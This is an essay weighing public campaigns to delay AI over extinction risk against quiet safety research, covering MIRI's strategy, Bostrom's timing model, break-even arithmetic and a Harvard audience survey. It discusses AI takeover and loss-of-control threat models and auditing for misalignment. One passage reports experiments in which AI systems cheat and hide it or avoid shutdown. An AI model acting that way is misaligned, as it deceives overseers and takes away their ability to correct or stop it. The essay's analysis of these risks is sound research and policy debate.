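# Public Campaigns to Delay AI Because of Extinction Risk, Compared with Quieter Technical Work

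## The two strategies and the argument for delay

Some researchers and campaigners believe that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill everyone on Earth. They mostly fear superintelligence, an AI system that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all cognitive work. Alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend, is still unsolved for such systems. A badly aligned superintelligence could lead to a loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct or stop the system. At worst, this could end in human extinction.

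People who fear that AI could cause human extinction disagree about how to act on that fear. Some make the extinction case, arguing in public that governments and companies should delay AI development because it could kill all humans. Others prefer quiet technical work, meaning research on making AI systems safe and on testing them, without a public campaign for delay. Delay means any slowing of frontier development (work on the most capable systems), from a company's short pause to a worldwide ban. Many campaigners want a moratorium, a halt that governments impose on a kind of AI development until stated conditions hold. Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) makes the extinction case bluntly. It calls for an international ban on building more powerful AI systems, arguing that no other preparation for AI will matter if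 nobody survives.

### From action to lower risk

A public campaign about extinction risk depends on other people's decisions. Some listeners have to believe the argument and care enough to act, and their concern has to reach the people who can slow development. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, expects broad condemnation of AI progress to influence job choices, company policies and national laws. If enough of those decisions change, frontier development slows. Even then, the risk falls only if someone uses the extra time well, by solving safety problems or by building institutions that can stop a dangerous system.

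Quiet technical work starts more narrowly, with a researcher who finds a method that makes a system safer or a test that exposes a dangerous one. For this to prevent a catastrophe, the method has to keep working as systems become more capable, and the company with the most dangerous system has to adopt it even if that takes extra money or time. A less careful developer also must not build such a system first. A plan on the Alignment Science Blog of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes the middle steps. Under the plan, developers audit a system at several points during its construction, using many methods in parallel. If an audit turns up signs of misalignment, they look for the approximate cause, rewind the later stages of training as far as necessary and try again. If they keep failing in the same ways, they change plans and explain as best they can why alignment looks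 intractable. If the company published that explanation, it would be among the best evidence a campaign for delay could have.

Technical work also depends on delay, because research takes time. Ryan Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) describes five scenarios with progressively less political will. In the most favourable, strong international cooperation provides ten years for safety work, and Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7%. In the least favourable, where almost nobody makes an effort, the figure is 75%. These are one researcher's guesses, and a takeover need not kill everyone, but in these scenarios greater political will gives researchers more time. Greenblatt nonetheless advises people to focus on the middle plans, where there is less political will, and on the staff and leaders of AI companies.

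People who value both strategies can still disagree about how to spend additional time and money, and about what to say publicly next. A week spent briefing legislators takes time away from experiments if a machine-learning researcher does it, but not if a retired diplomat does. In a related complaint about the word "we", Grace says people reject slowing AI because it would damage the safety community's friendships with AI developers, and forget that many people outside that community could call for a slowdown.

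Money can be split between campaigning and technical work about as easily as labour, but public statements are harder to split because speaking out for one strategy can hamper the other. A safety researcher who tells newspapers that an employer's product may kill everyone could find that managers stop seeking their advice. But some advocates, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, hold that people who expect extinction should say so plainly.

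Counting the conditions each strategy depends on does not settle which is better. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses a report in which Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher compare four scenarios for AI governance and favour building the means to halt development. According to the post, a halt depends on the fewest conditions. That is an advantage if all the conditions are about equally hard to meet, but a single one, such as agreement between rival governments, could easily be harder to meet than all the conditions of another plan together.

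### The premises

Without the campaign language, the argument for delay has three premises:

1. Advanced AI may cause human extinction.
2. More time before the most capable systems arrive would lower the chance of extinction.
3. That reduction is worth more than whatever people lose by waiting.

If all three premises are true, delay is worthwhile, but it does not follow that anyone should campaign for it by talking about extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that chip export restrictions, taxes on data centres and laws against layoffs would probably all slow AI a little, whatever their sponsors intended. The two camps disagree mostly about how to word the demand for delay, which the premises do not settle.

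The argument for delay can begin from a low chance of extinction. In an interview with the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), the economist Charles Jones starts from the US government's general valuation of a statistical life at $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of one death is worth $100,000, more than a year of American output per person (about $86,000). Grace reports that the median machine-learning researcher in surveys put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 5 to 10%. However, Jones's calculation measures the value of safety in money, and the most serious harm from delay may be lost lives.

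Whether extra time helps depends on when it comes and who can use it. Bostrom expects only moderate safety progress until artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, because until then researchers must work on precursors. Once they can study AGI itself, he expects weeks or months of very rapid progress, then diminishing returns. If he is right, a year gained at the end is worth far more than a year gained now. A pause might even add risk, because if chips and algorithms kept improving during it, capability could jump suddenly when it ended, before anyone had a chance to adapt.

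### How delay became discussable

For years, the people most worried about extinction from AI rarely discussed slowing it down, which prompted Grace to write her essay in December 2022. She opens with a mock dialogue in which worried people spend a decade and a half trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence and give up. They then dismiss the idea of asking others not to build a dangerous one, because that would require coordinating a lot of people. Grace objects that the same community puts enormous effort into an enormous technical problem but dismisses a large political one. By slowing down, she means reducing AI progress in general, moving effort from riskier work to other work, or halting categories of work until there is strong confidence in their safety. Her first-pass answer to whether people should try is a strong "probably".

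The essay lists ten objections. Three come from the blogger Scott Alexander: delay would let less careful companies and countries take the lead, coordinating the whole world is extremely difficult, and agitation would betray friends of the safety community among AI developers, whose goodwill keeps safety on the agenda. Grace had heard the other seven in conversation. Three of these are that delay is futile because everyone would die a few years later anyway, that nobody can convince AI professors, let alone the public, and that humanity cannot forgo powerful AI forever. A fourth is that fast progress may be safer than slow progress, or that safety work may be useful only just before the dangerous system arrives. The last three are that particular methods, such as refusing jobs in AI development, do more harm than good, that advanced AI would protect people from other catastrophes, and that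 regulators do not understand the technology.

She answers largely with precedents, arguing that societies hold back valuable technologies out of caution all the time. Her examples include nuclear power, geoengineering and the cloning and genetic modification of humans, which scientists in many countries barely pursue even though their governments never formally agreed to abstain. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. These cases show that restraint is common, but they are weaker evidence that a campaign can produce it on purpose and in time. The vaccine ban is also a good example of caution doing harm.

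She replies to the charge of betrayal that AI researchers do not want to destroy the world either, so asking them for caution is a way of cooperating with them. She adds that people who are really worried about retaliation from developers should say so and drop the moral language. She responds to the argument about racing with some small game-theoretic models in which speeding up is often a mistake. The whole strategy depends on persuading people, but her evidence that this can be done is thin and mainly anecdotal. She reports that taxi drivers, a makeup artist and her own therapist all followed the argument without much trouble.

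Grace also lists a less altruistic motive for haste. People alive today might hope that AI will arrive in time to save them from old age. This idea has since received much more serious attention.

### Why extinction, and for whose sake

Many early arguments about AI risk began with longtermism, the view that people should do much more to protect the interests of future generations. Alexander (2022), in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, objected that this was a strange way to introduce something that might kill "you and everyone you know" within a few decades. Listeners who hear about descendants in the year 30,000 must first accept a contested philosophy. If they hear instead that they could die themselves, they only have to judge whether there is a real chance that everyone dies soon, which is what any disagreement should be about. This is why extinction looks like such a natural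 reason to delay AI.

The philosopher William MacAskill, a leading advocate of longtermism, warned in reply to Alexander that if campaigners convince people who care only about the present that AI will be momentous, some of them will become accelerationists, people who want AI sooner. They will see the prospect of very long and happy lives and judge the risk of misalignment small by comparison. *A case against strong longtermism*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a milder worry. It relays Eli Lifland's argument that reducing extinction risk is not much more effective than the best ways of helping people now, unless future generations count. That matters to donors choosing where to give, but voters can decide whether to support a law without ranking it against every charity.

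Some effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) have gone further and denied that the usual case for delay is utilitarian. The usual case within the movement is that extinction would destroy nearly all future value, so even a slight cut in its probability outweighs a long wait. This reasoning is straightforward for an asteroid, which would leave nothing behind. After an AI takeover, however, there would still be AI systems, which might build their own civilisation and might have experiences or preferences that matter morally. A utilitarian who counts welfare wherever it occurs cannot simply assume that such a future would be worth less than a human one. The preference for human survival must then come from attachment to the species, and meanwhile the delay deprives existing people of medicine that AI might have brought them.

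Some defenders of delay reply that nobody knows whether AI systems would have welfare that counts, and that this ignorance is no reason to treat the two futures as equal. They add that each human generation passes on much of what it cares about through genes and culture, whereas a misaligned system by definition did not take on the goals people meant it to have. The objectors answer that AI systems learn from human writing and may turn out less alien than this suggests, and that uncertainty about their welfare is no reason to assume the human future is better either. Other defenders of delay concede the objection, saying that they want humanity to continue and are not strict utilitarians.

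The concession does very little harm to a public campaign, since few voters are impartial utilitarians. But the objection does mean that an advocate who tells listeners they need no theory about future generations cannot then cite trillions of future lives to show that any delay is worth it. The advocate must also count the benefits that living people would forgo.

### The break-even sum

*Guys I might be an e/acc*, a post on the forum LessWrong whose title refers to effective accelerationism, comes close to what MacAskill feared. Its author had mostly agreed with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global ban, but then made a rough calculation starting from 60 million deaths a year and ended up doubtful about a pause.

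*How many people die and how many are born each year?* (Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023), a page that Our World in Data keeps up to date, gives 63 million deaths in 2025 and a population of around 8.2 billion, so about 0.77% of people die each year. The simplest calculation assumes that safe AI would have prevented all of these deaths. On that assumption, 0.77% of the people now alive would die because of a year's delay, while extinction would kill all of them. The delay therefore prevents at least as many expected deaths as it causes only if it lowers the probability of extinction by at least 0.77 percentage points.

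Two of the assumptions are easy to vary. Let *d* be the share of people who die in a year and *s* the share of those deaths that safe AI would prevent. Let *w* be the value of all the future people whom extinction would rule out, in multiples of everyone now alive. Delay breaks even when it cuts the risk by *s* × *d* / (1 + *w*). In percentage points per year of delay:

| Deaths that safe AI would prevent | Future people count for nothing | Count as much as everyone alive | Count 9 times as much | Count 99 times as much |
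|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.077 | 0.0077 |
| Half | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.038 | 0.0038 |
| A tenth | 0.077 | 0.038 | 0.0077 | 0.0008 |

Even a modest concern for future people therefore makes a large difference. Someone who gives them a hundredth of the weight that longtermists do may still end up far to the right of the table.

*s* is lower if one believes that AI would never prevent some deaths, or that ordinary medicine would have made the same advances anyway. The years needed to test and distribute new medicines are not a reason to lower it. A year's delay moves the whole schedule back by a year, trials included, so it still results in one year's worth of preventable deaths, though they occur later.

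The break-even point also depends on the starting risk, because AI can save people who would otherwise die only if it does not kill everyone first. If the risk today is 50%, an immediate launch is half as likely to save them, so a year's delay breaks even if it cuts the risk by about 0.39 percentage points instead of 0.77.

The required cut in risk grows roughly in proportion to the length of the delay, so a ten-year delay would have to lower the risk by nearly 8 percentage points. Someone who puts the total risk at 2% and thinks a decade would halve it should reject the delay if only existing people count, but accept it if future people count nine times as much. Greenblatt's guesses run from 75% down to 7%, a difference of 68 points, though most of that presumably reflects effort and cooperation, not time alone. With numbers near those, delay is easily justified even if only existing people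 count, and the disagreement is mostly about whether time lowers the risk rather than about ethics.

Bostrom does the calculation in years of life. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that after a successful launch they would die at the rate of healthy 20-year-olds, which gives about 1,400 years. If the only choice were between launching now and never launching, launching would raise life expectancy at any extinction risk below 97%. When waiting is possible and safety improves steadily, the best wait is

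*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[ *p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ],

where *p* is the risk today, *r* the rate at which safety work shrinks it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the logarithm is zero or negative, the best wait is none. Take safety work that removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. At a starting risk of 5% the formula gives no delay. At 20% it gives about eight months, and at 50% a little over nine years. Very slow safety progress also favours launching early, unless the risk is extreme, because waiting then buys almost nothing.

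These results assume a constant death rate, which has to be 2.5% a year to leave people 40 years on average. That is more than three times the actual 0.77%, because real death rates are low for the young and climb with age. The model therefore overstates how many people would die during a short delay. With 0.77% in the same formula, the eight months become about eleven years. That figure is somewhat too high, since a population that waits also grows older, but even on the narrow view that only existing people count, the case for some delay is stronger than it appears from Bostrom's numbers.

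The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Full speed ahead!*, thinks Bostrom's calculation measures the wrong thing. He doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. Many existing people also care about future generations, a preference that the calculation omits. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone takes such a step. In a LessWrong discussion of his paper *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom defends the existing-people view only as one component of a fuller ethics, and grants that his calculation leaves out some preferences people have, such as not wanting the world to end. Häggström's point about consent is awkward for quiet technical work, because people cannot consent to a risk that nobody has told them about.

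### Four questions for each case

A campaign has only a chance of causing delay, but the break-even calculation treats delay as something a person can simply choose. The deaths from waiting occur only if the campaign wins, whereas the research hours and goodwill are lost beforehand, whatever the outcome. This raises four questions about any particular campaign, bill or pause.

Agreement in a survey only partly shows whether a campaign's message persuades people, because they may believe that AI could kill them and still worry more about the price of food.

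For persuasion to delay AI, concern has to lead people with power in a company or government to slow development, and the slowdown has to bind the developers who matter.

The value of a delay depends on how the time is used. A year's delay could help a great deal if safety researchers spend it testing a nearly finished system, but it could do more harm than good if development moves to a less careful country.

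Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or just the push for one, could backfire. An early pause may come to look pointless and leave people less willing to pause later. If no catastrophe follows, people who warned of one may lose credibility. AI companies may also unite defensively and sideline their own safety researchers. He also says that a failed call for a pause might do some good, for instance by making funding for safety research look like the moderate alternative.

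## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's move from research to public warnings

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, spent much of two decades on quiet technical work before it made warning the public about extinction its priority. Few organisations have seriously tried both strategies, and MIRI's leaders have explained at length why they switched.

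### Why MIRI lost hope in research

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the institute in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. At first they wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky later decided this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. MIRI (2024) recounts this history in a strategy update by Malo Bourgon, its new chief executive. In 2013, after some years of building a community around the problem, the staff took up agent foundations (theoretical work on how an ideal agent would reason and pursue goals). In 2017 they moved to new, more engineering-heavy research projects.

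In December 2020 Nate Soares, then the institute's chief executive, wrote that this push had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort.

Bourgon's argument rests on a judgement about the whole field, since one small institute's failed programme is weak evidence about it. He writes that people know vastly less about aligning smarter-than-human systems than they probably need to, and that most alignment researchers either work on side issues or assume away the core difficulties. MIRI's researchers also thought time was short. When they polled themselves in autumn 2023, their median forecast was that AGI was nine years away.

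One critic replied under the update that somebody could still solve alignment within ten years, perhaps much sooner. By the critic's count, only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches, and many of them shared the same assumptions. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether because they all believed in absolute rest, and the problem went away when Einstein dropped that assumption. This is a good reason to keep some researchers working on strange ideas, but it barely weakens the argument for delay. If breakthroughs are sudden and unpredictable, a delay gives researchers more chances to make one.

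The public turned out to be easier to talk to than MIRI had expected. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in TIME for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, and the article was the magazine's highest-traffic page for a week. The heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI then signed a one-sentence statement that put extinction risk from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. At a Senate forum that Bourgon attended, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking the guests for their probability of doom. MIRI had long thought an international agreement would be so difficult that a technical solution was more likely. Bourgon now thought an agreement was the more likely of the two. He still considered policy work very unlikely to save anyone, but thought everything else was even less likely to.

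Soares and Yudkowsky make the unusual proposal that humans use the extra time to make themselves smarter, for instance by running human minds on computers, and then leave alignment to their improved successors rather than to today's researchers. A moratorium long enough for that could last decades, and would have to lower the risk a great deal to justify the wait. Someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky can easily justify such a delay, but someone who puts the total risk at 5% would need to count the interests of future people or ask for a much shorter one.

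MIRI's research manager, Lisa Thiergart, disagreed with the switch. In a footnote to the update, she accepted a short-term push on policy but argued that MIRI had more to offer through research over the longer run. She wanted technical work that regulators could use, such as safety standards and ways to measure compliance. She would have addressed MIRI's arguments to government science advisers, regulators and decision makers inside AI companies, and backed them with experiments where possible, instead of taking philosophical arguments to the public. She also doubted that hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years was more promising than influencing the companies directly.

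### Staff and money

MIRI began scaling back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, well before it started moving to communications and governance in 2023. *April 2024 Newsletter* (Stewart, 2024) describes the new leadership: Bourgon was promoted from chief operating officer, Soares became president, and two senior hires took charge of research (Thiergart) and communications (Gretta Duleba). MIRI did not cancel promising research to fund public campaigning, so it is a poor example of campaigning that takes resources from research, whatever may be true of the field as a whole.

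MIRI's total spending has changed less than what the money is spent on. Between 2019 and 2023 it spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year, with the peak in 2020. MIRI (2025) put spending for 2025 at about $7.1 million and expected about $8 million for 2026, with $3.2 million for outreach, $2.6 million for operations and $2.3 million for research. The research budget includes most of the governance work, such as studies of how inspectors could monitor AI chips under a treaty. The institute still supports what it calls a small amount of alignment research, which must therefore cost well under $2.3 million.

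At the end of 2025, the communications team had roughly seven full-time members, including Yudkowsky and Soares. By March 2026, MIRI (2026) reported that the team had grown from 5 people to 13, presumably not counting those two.

Staff had worried that donors who once paid for alignment research might not pay for a campaign. In December 2025 MIRI had enough money for another 15 months and held its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million (MIRI, 2025). According to MIRI, this brought in $1.8 million from small donors and $1.6 million in matching funds. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) estimates that about 350 people gave. Of these, 195 were new, though returning donors supplied 62% of the money. In January 2026 a single donor offered $2.9 million, and soon afterwards Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million.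 Those two gifts came to about seven times what the small donors had raised, so MIRI's campaign to persuade the general public has so far depended on a few large donors.

### The communications strategy of 2024

In May 2024, MIRI set out its public campaign in a document by Duleba (MIRI, 2024). It aims to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. MIRI still wants humanity to build superintelligence eventually, but only after people have learned how to do it safely. Until governments are ready for a shutdown, Duleba asks them and the AI companies to install an "off-switch", meaning international controls on computing power, along with legal procedures that would let governments halt dangerous development quickly if they chose to.

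She argues that legislators form coalitions by trading concessions, and she expects this process to leave most bills meant to keep humanity alive too weak to matter. She concludes that lawmakers will pass and enforce strong enough laws if, and only if, they understand that misaligned superintelligence will kill everyone, including their own children.

A worldwide halt plausibly requires governments to be concerned about extinction, since none is likely to agree to one while pursuing some other goal. Delay in general does not require that concern, because legislators can vote for milder measures, such as chip export controls, without considering extinction.

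Warnings about AI danger may not be enough to persuade politicians to support a pause. J.D. Vance, the US vice-president, had read *AI 2027*, a scenario about a race to superintelligence, when an interviewer asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, a 2025 essay by Soares, quotes Vance's answer that he did not know, because China might not pause as well. Soares takes this as a good sign, since Vance was discussing the real problem. But Vance followed the argument about danger reasonably well and remained unconvinced about stopping. He lacked some assurance about China, which a description of the danger cannot provide.

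Duleba most wants to reach lawmakers and their staff. Many of them cannot check MIRI's claims, so she also wants to reach the people they ask for advice, particularly those with experience in national security. She wants to reach the general public as well, because elected politicians want to please their constituents. Most of the material for these audiences is introductory. Duleba also reserves some effort for highly technical readers, partly because they make the most committed supporters and partly because only they can hold MIRI to a high standard. She does not expect to win over a large majority of recognised AI experts and does not think she needs to. That may be optimistic, since a senator who hears that AI will kill everyone is quite likely to ask one of those experts about it.

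MIRI's plan for reaching people is fairly standard. Somebody hears about the danger on a talk show or social media, looks MIRI up, reads its website or a book, and then follows its news. MIRI decided to begin with the material meant to last, including a short book for general readers.

Several people had advised Duleba to be more diplomatic, to stay within the Overton window (the range of opinions that sound respectable) and to save up credibility. She gives three reasons for refusing. First, many other organisations already take the diplomatic approach, and many of their staff agree with MIRI in private but soften the message in public, so there is room for someone candid. Second, audiences can tell when somebody is managing them. Third, the measures MIRI wants are so drastic that she thinks only the full message can motivate anyone to take them.

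Duleba's argument about other organisations is good, but it justifies bluntness from only some of the people worried about AI. If everyone took her advice, there would be no gap left to fill and nobody would be doing the coalition work. She offers no evidence about what audiences can tell. Her point about drastic measures follows if she is right about how strong laws come about, so it has the same problem as that claim.

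She concedes that MIRI may be "discounted or uninvited in the short term", but expects it to keep a reputation for straight talk in return. The communications team leaves protests and grassroots organising to others. It doesn't build demonstrations of frightening AI abilities, because it believes that by the time anyone can demonstrate the worst ones it will be too late. It also doesn't try to make Yudkowsky more famous, since demands on his time and energy already hold the team up. American tax law limits how much policy work MIRI can do as a charity, so it cooperates with groups that are freer to lobby.

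### Soares's case for courage

In his essay, Soares extends the same advice to everyone who fears AI, especially people who work on AI policy. He thinks that people who seem ashamed of believing in extinction risk teach their listeners to find the belief shameful. He defines courage as saying plainly what you think the real problem is. Someone speaking to a senator can do this politely and add that the senator is free to disagree.

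He describes a dinner with an elected official in late 2024, where he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern anyone raised was that future AI might help Iran produce nuclear material. The official replied with a much bigger worry, that superintelligence could wipe out humanity and that the process might start within three years. Only the official had been blunt, so although the story shows that a cautious speaker can badly underestimate a listener, it doesn't show how a less worried official would have reacted to the full message.

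Soares's other evidence is a count of endorsements for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he was about to publish with Yudkowsky. They approached about seven national security professionals. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Most people with whom they had some remote personal connection also said yes. Soares also reports that celebrities rarely answered cold emails, and that most people who work in AI and most elected officials declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book privately, but none would yet do so in public.

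The essay also discusses SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that, in Soares's summary, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The legislature weakened the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it anyway. One of the drafters, a friend of Soares, concluded that a slightly milder bill might have survived. Soares, who had advised the drafters to name the threat of extinction explicitly in the bill and regulate accordingly, drew the opposite lesson. He points to Vance and Senator Ted Cruz, who talked about AI regulation as a burden on an ordinary young industry and a help to China or the big incumbents. He thinks a bill that requires paperwork makes its sponsors look as if they do not believe their own warnings. Soares admits that he and his friend each saw the episode as support for what they already thought, so it cannot settle their disagreement.

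*A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* drew a long discussion on LessWrong. One critic asked whose vote a stronger bill would have changed, since it surely would not have won over the AI companies and venture capitalists who had lobbied against the existing one. Soares replied that he remembered telling the drafters his version would be less likely to pass but would do more good to the public conversation, though he acknowledged that this memory might be hindsight. The two sides disagree less about the politics than about the purpose of a bill. The critic wanted a law that did some good on the merits, while Soares wanted legislators to hear the real reason for the bill and believed they had learned the wrong one from the weak version.

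The critic also thought that opinion in Washington had moved almost entirely because AI systems got better. Soares thinks that improved capabilities explain less of the change. Congressional staff were already receptive when he began meeting them in the summer of 2023, and he thinks that stories and experiments in which an AI system cheats and hides it, or avoids a shutdown, have influenced opinion at least as much. If he is right, the campaign has benefited considerably from researchers who study such behaviour, many of whom do quiet technical work.

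### When candour helps and when it costs

The endorsements suggest that candour wins agreement more easily than it wins public support. A retired general or a famous economist risks little by calling a book important. A member of Congress who endorses it has to defend an alarming claim to voters and colleagues, and the members who liked it had so far kept quiet. Their silence matters for a strategy that depends on legislation, because members vote publicly. They may become more willing to speak as the claim becomes more familiar, as MIRI hopes, and their private praise at least suggests that they were still willing to talk to the authors despite the book's bluntness.

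Trust also depends on whether the speaker's demand fits the danger described. Soares has a point that a warning of extinction sounds odd when followed by a request for annual reports. But a speaker can honestly present a modest request as a first step, as Duleba does with her proposal for an off-switch.

Much of the disagreement on LessWrong concerned people who are less certain than Soares. One participant, speaking for those who put the chance of doom nearer 25%, thought that a coalition to stop AI might leave the world much worse off in many of the possible outcomes. Someone who believes that cannot honestly say that AI development is ridiculous and must stop, at least without saying what should replace it. The participant compared the slogan to that of Iranian leftists who agreed that the Shah had to go and then got a revolution they did not want. Another person answered that many such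 people do wish the race would stop, but that outsiders get the impression they consider stopping naive. Both can be right, and many safety researchers who report their actual beliefs will have a much more complicated message than MIRI's.

Other commenters worried that when a speaker treats a contested claim as obvious, listeners may wonder whether the speaker thinks they are idiots, and will find it harder to say they disagree. Soares accepted this and said he had never meant that anyone should pretend. He still believes that many people get lost in arguments over whether the risk is 25% or 90% and forget to mention that they find the whole enterprise reckless.

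The wording of Yudkowsky's TIME article took attention away from the treaty it was meant to support. The article told governments to be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Yudkowsky was describing how to enforce an international agreement, but the phrase is easy to quote without that context. A member of MIRI's communications staff, who had helped edit the draft before joining, later wrote that they had not anticipated how people would receive the phrase and would probably have reworded it to make the meaning clearer. The staff member was comfortable calling that a mistake, but the admission covers only the phrasing, not the position. It still casts some doubt on the idea that audiences reward whoever speaks most plainly.

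A commenter on Bourgon's update raised a longer-term risk. If MIRI tells everyone that alignment is extremely hard, and the next few years bring progress, or what looks like progress to most people, the institute could lose so much credibility that nobody listens to its other warnings. Another commenter thought MIRI should accept that risk. In this view, MIRI should say what it believes, and if it proves wrong, people should trust it less and trust whoever was right more. That seems reasonable for a single institute, but the public may not distinguish between MIRI and more moderate researchers, who would then lose credibility over a prediction they never made.

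### The book

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published on 16 September 2025, was the most expensive test yet of blunt public warnings. It states that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone on Earth will die, and that this is not exaggerated for effect. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander writes that MIRI thinks the public is sick of hedged, focus-grouped language and might rise up against AI if someone made a clear case.

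*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reached the New York Times bestseller lists at once, ranking seventh in combined print and e-book nonfiction and eighth in hardcover nonfiction, according to the LessWrong post *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*. A rank depends on what else is selling that week, so it is only a rough guide to the number of readers. The book cost MIRI far more to produce and promote than it brought in. Audible and the New Yorker put it on their lists of the year's best books, and its endorsers ranged from Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, to Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon.

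Reviewers disagreed about the book. Tom Whipple of The Times found the argument credible and could see no way out of it, and David Shariatmadari recommended it in The Guardian to anyone who cares about the future. In The New York Times, Stephen Marche compared the book to a Scientology manual. Adam Becker, in The Atlantic, called the authors earnest but simply wrong, and complained that they had made no scientific case from evidence. Three other reviewers took the danger seriously but doubted the authors' certainty, and a weaker claim could probably have persuaded them. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, thought the situation worrying, but much less so than the authors claimed. Steven Levy of Wired found their scenarios too bizarre to be true but admitted that he could not be sure. Clara Collier, in the effective altruist magazine Asterisk, found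 the book less coherent than the authors' earlier writing and thought it left some premises unexplained.

Soares puts it more gently in an August interview with the Brazilian magazine Exame, *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* (2026). He compares the book's title to a warning that a bus is heading for a cliff. A tree on the cliff face might conceivably catch the bus, but it is sensible to stop before arguing about the exact odds. This claim is much weaker than the book's, but it still supports the demand for a halt, and Marcus would have found it harder to object to.

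It is harder to tell whether the book changed any decisions. At the end of 2025, MIRI said that interviews with the authors had reached millions of viewers, that conversations with policymakers had become more productive than a year earlier, and that several members of Congress had credited the book with influencing their thinking. It called the results promising but said it was too early to judge them with confidence. MIRI ran the campaign and made these claims in a document asking for donations. AI systems also improved a great deal that year, so the book may not have caused any change in policymakers' views.

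### Plans for 2026

For 2026, MIRI planned to write less new material itself and to help other people warn their own audiences. It also wanted to hire someone to measure which arguments work, though its strategy had committed it to one kind of argument two years earlier. According to a MIRI recruitment notice, the 2025 team's purpose was to make the book launch go well, while the new team would present MIRI's views to as many people as possible, with some priority for particular groups.

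The governance staff planned to turn a draft treaty into packages that a politician could use, such as the legislative steps to make tamper-proof monitoring of AI chips compulsory. In the outline Soares gave Exame, the United States and China would treat advanced chips much like fissile material, with known locations and international monitoring. He thinks an agreement between them would be enough to stop any company or third country from reaching superintelligence alone. He compares safety teams at AI companies to alchemists who install extractor fans in the laboratory, which help but do not make the potion of immortality work.

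*Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) introduces MIRI's most surprising project, a news service that publishes seven days a week and covers jobs, robots, privacy and AI-generated junk as well as extinction. MIRI hopes that readers who come for those other subjects will be more willing to listen to its views on long-term danger. In the LessWrong discussion, Soares had argued that talking about other concerns wastes opportunities and confuses people about what really worries you. He was criticizing speakers who hide their main fear behind a milder one, which StopWatch does not do. Still, a team that had sworn off focus-grouped politics now uses jobs and privacy to find an audience for its warnings about extinction, roughly as its pragmatic friends had been recommending.

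Aaron Scher writes that MIRI has been warning of extinction for over two decades and that the danger has only recently become known in the policy world. Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed his piece on behalf of MIRI.

### The Harvard survey

The best figures on how listeners respond to MIRI in person come from a public talk at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked the audience the same questions before and after the talk. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on the book's argument. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised objections, such as that language models learn from human writing and may therefore grasp human values better than earlier kinds of AI would have. Audience questions took about another 13 minutes.

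For the main question, people chose one of seven ranges for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, if companies proceed largely unimpeded. They also rated their confidence and said whether they agreed that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority. About 180 people attended, with 129 answering beforehand and 113 afterwards. Kestin and Soares could match the before and after answers of 89 people.

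The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, counting each answer as the midpoint of its range. Most people (54) gave the same answer twice, while 29 went up and 6 went down. The median rose much more than the mean, from the range around 50% to the next one, around 70%, but a median can jump a whole range when only a few people near the middle change their answers.

| Familiarity with the topic before the talk | People | Moved up | Same | Moved down | Mean change, percentage points |
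|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert (self-described) | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 |
| All, including one person who knew nothing of it | 89 | 29 | 54 | 6 | +6 |

Among the people with little prior familiarity, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Of the ten experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. All the groups had started from similar estimates, so the differences appeared during the event. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have gained more from the objections. The experts may also have heard Soares's arguments before. A change in two of ten people could easily be due to chance, and Kestin and Soares call the evidence for a real decline weak.

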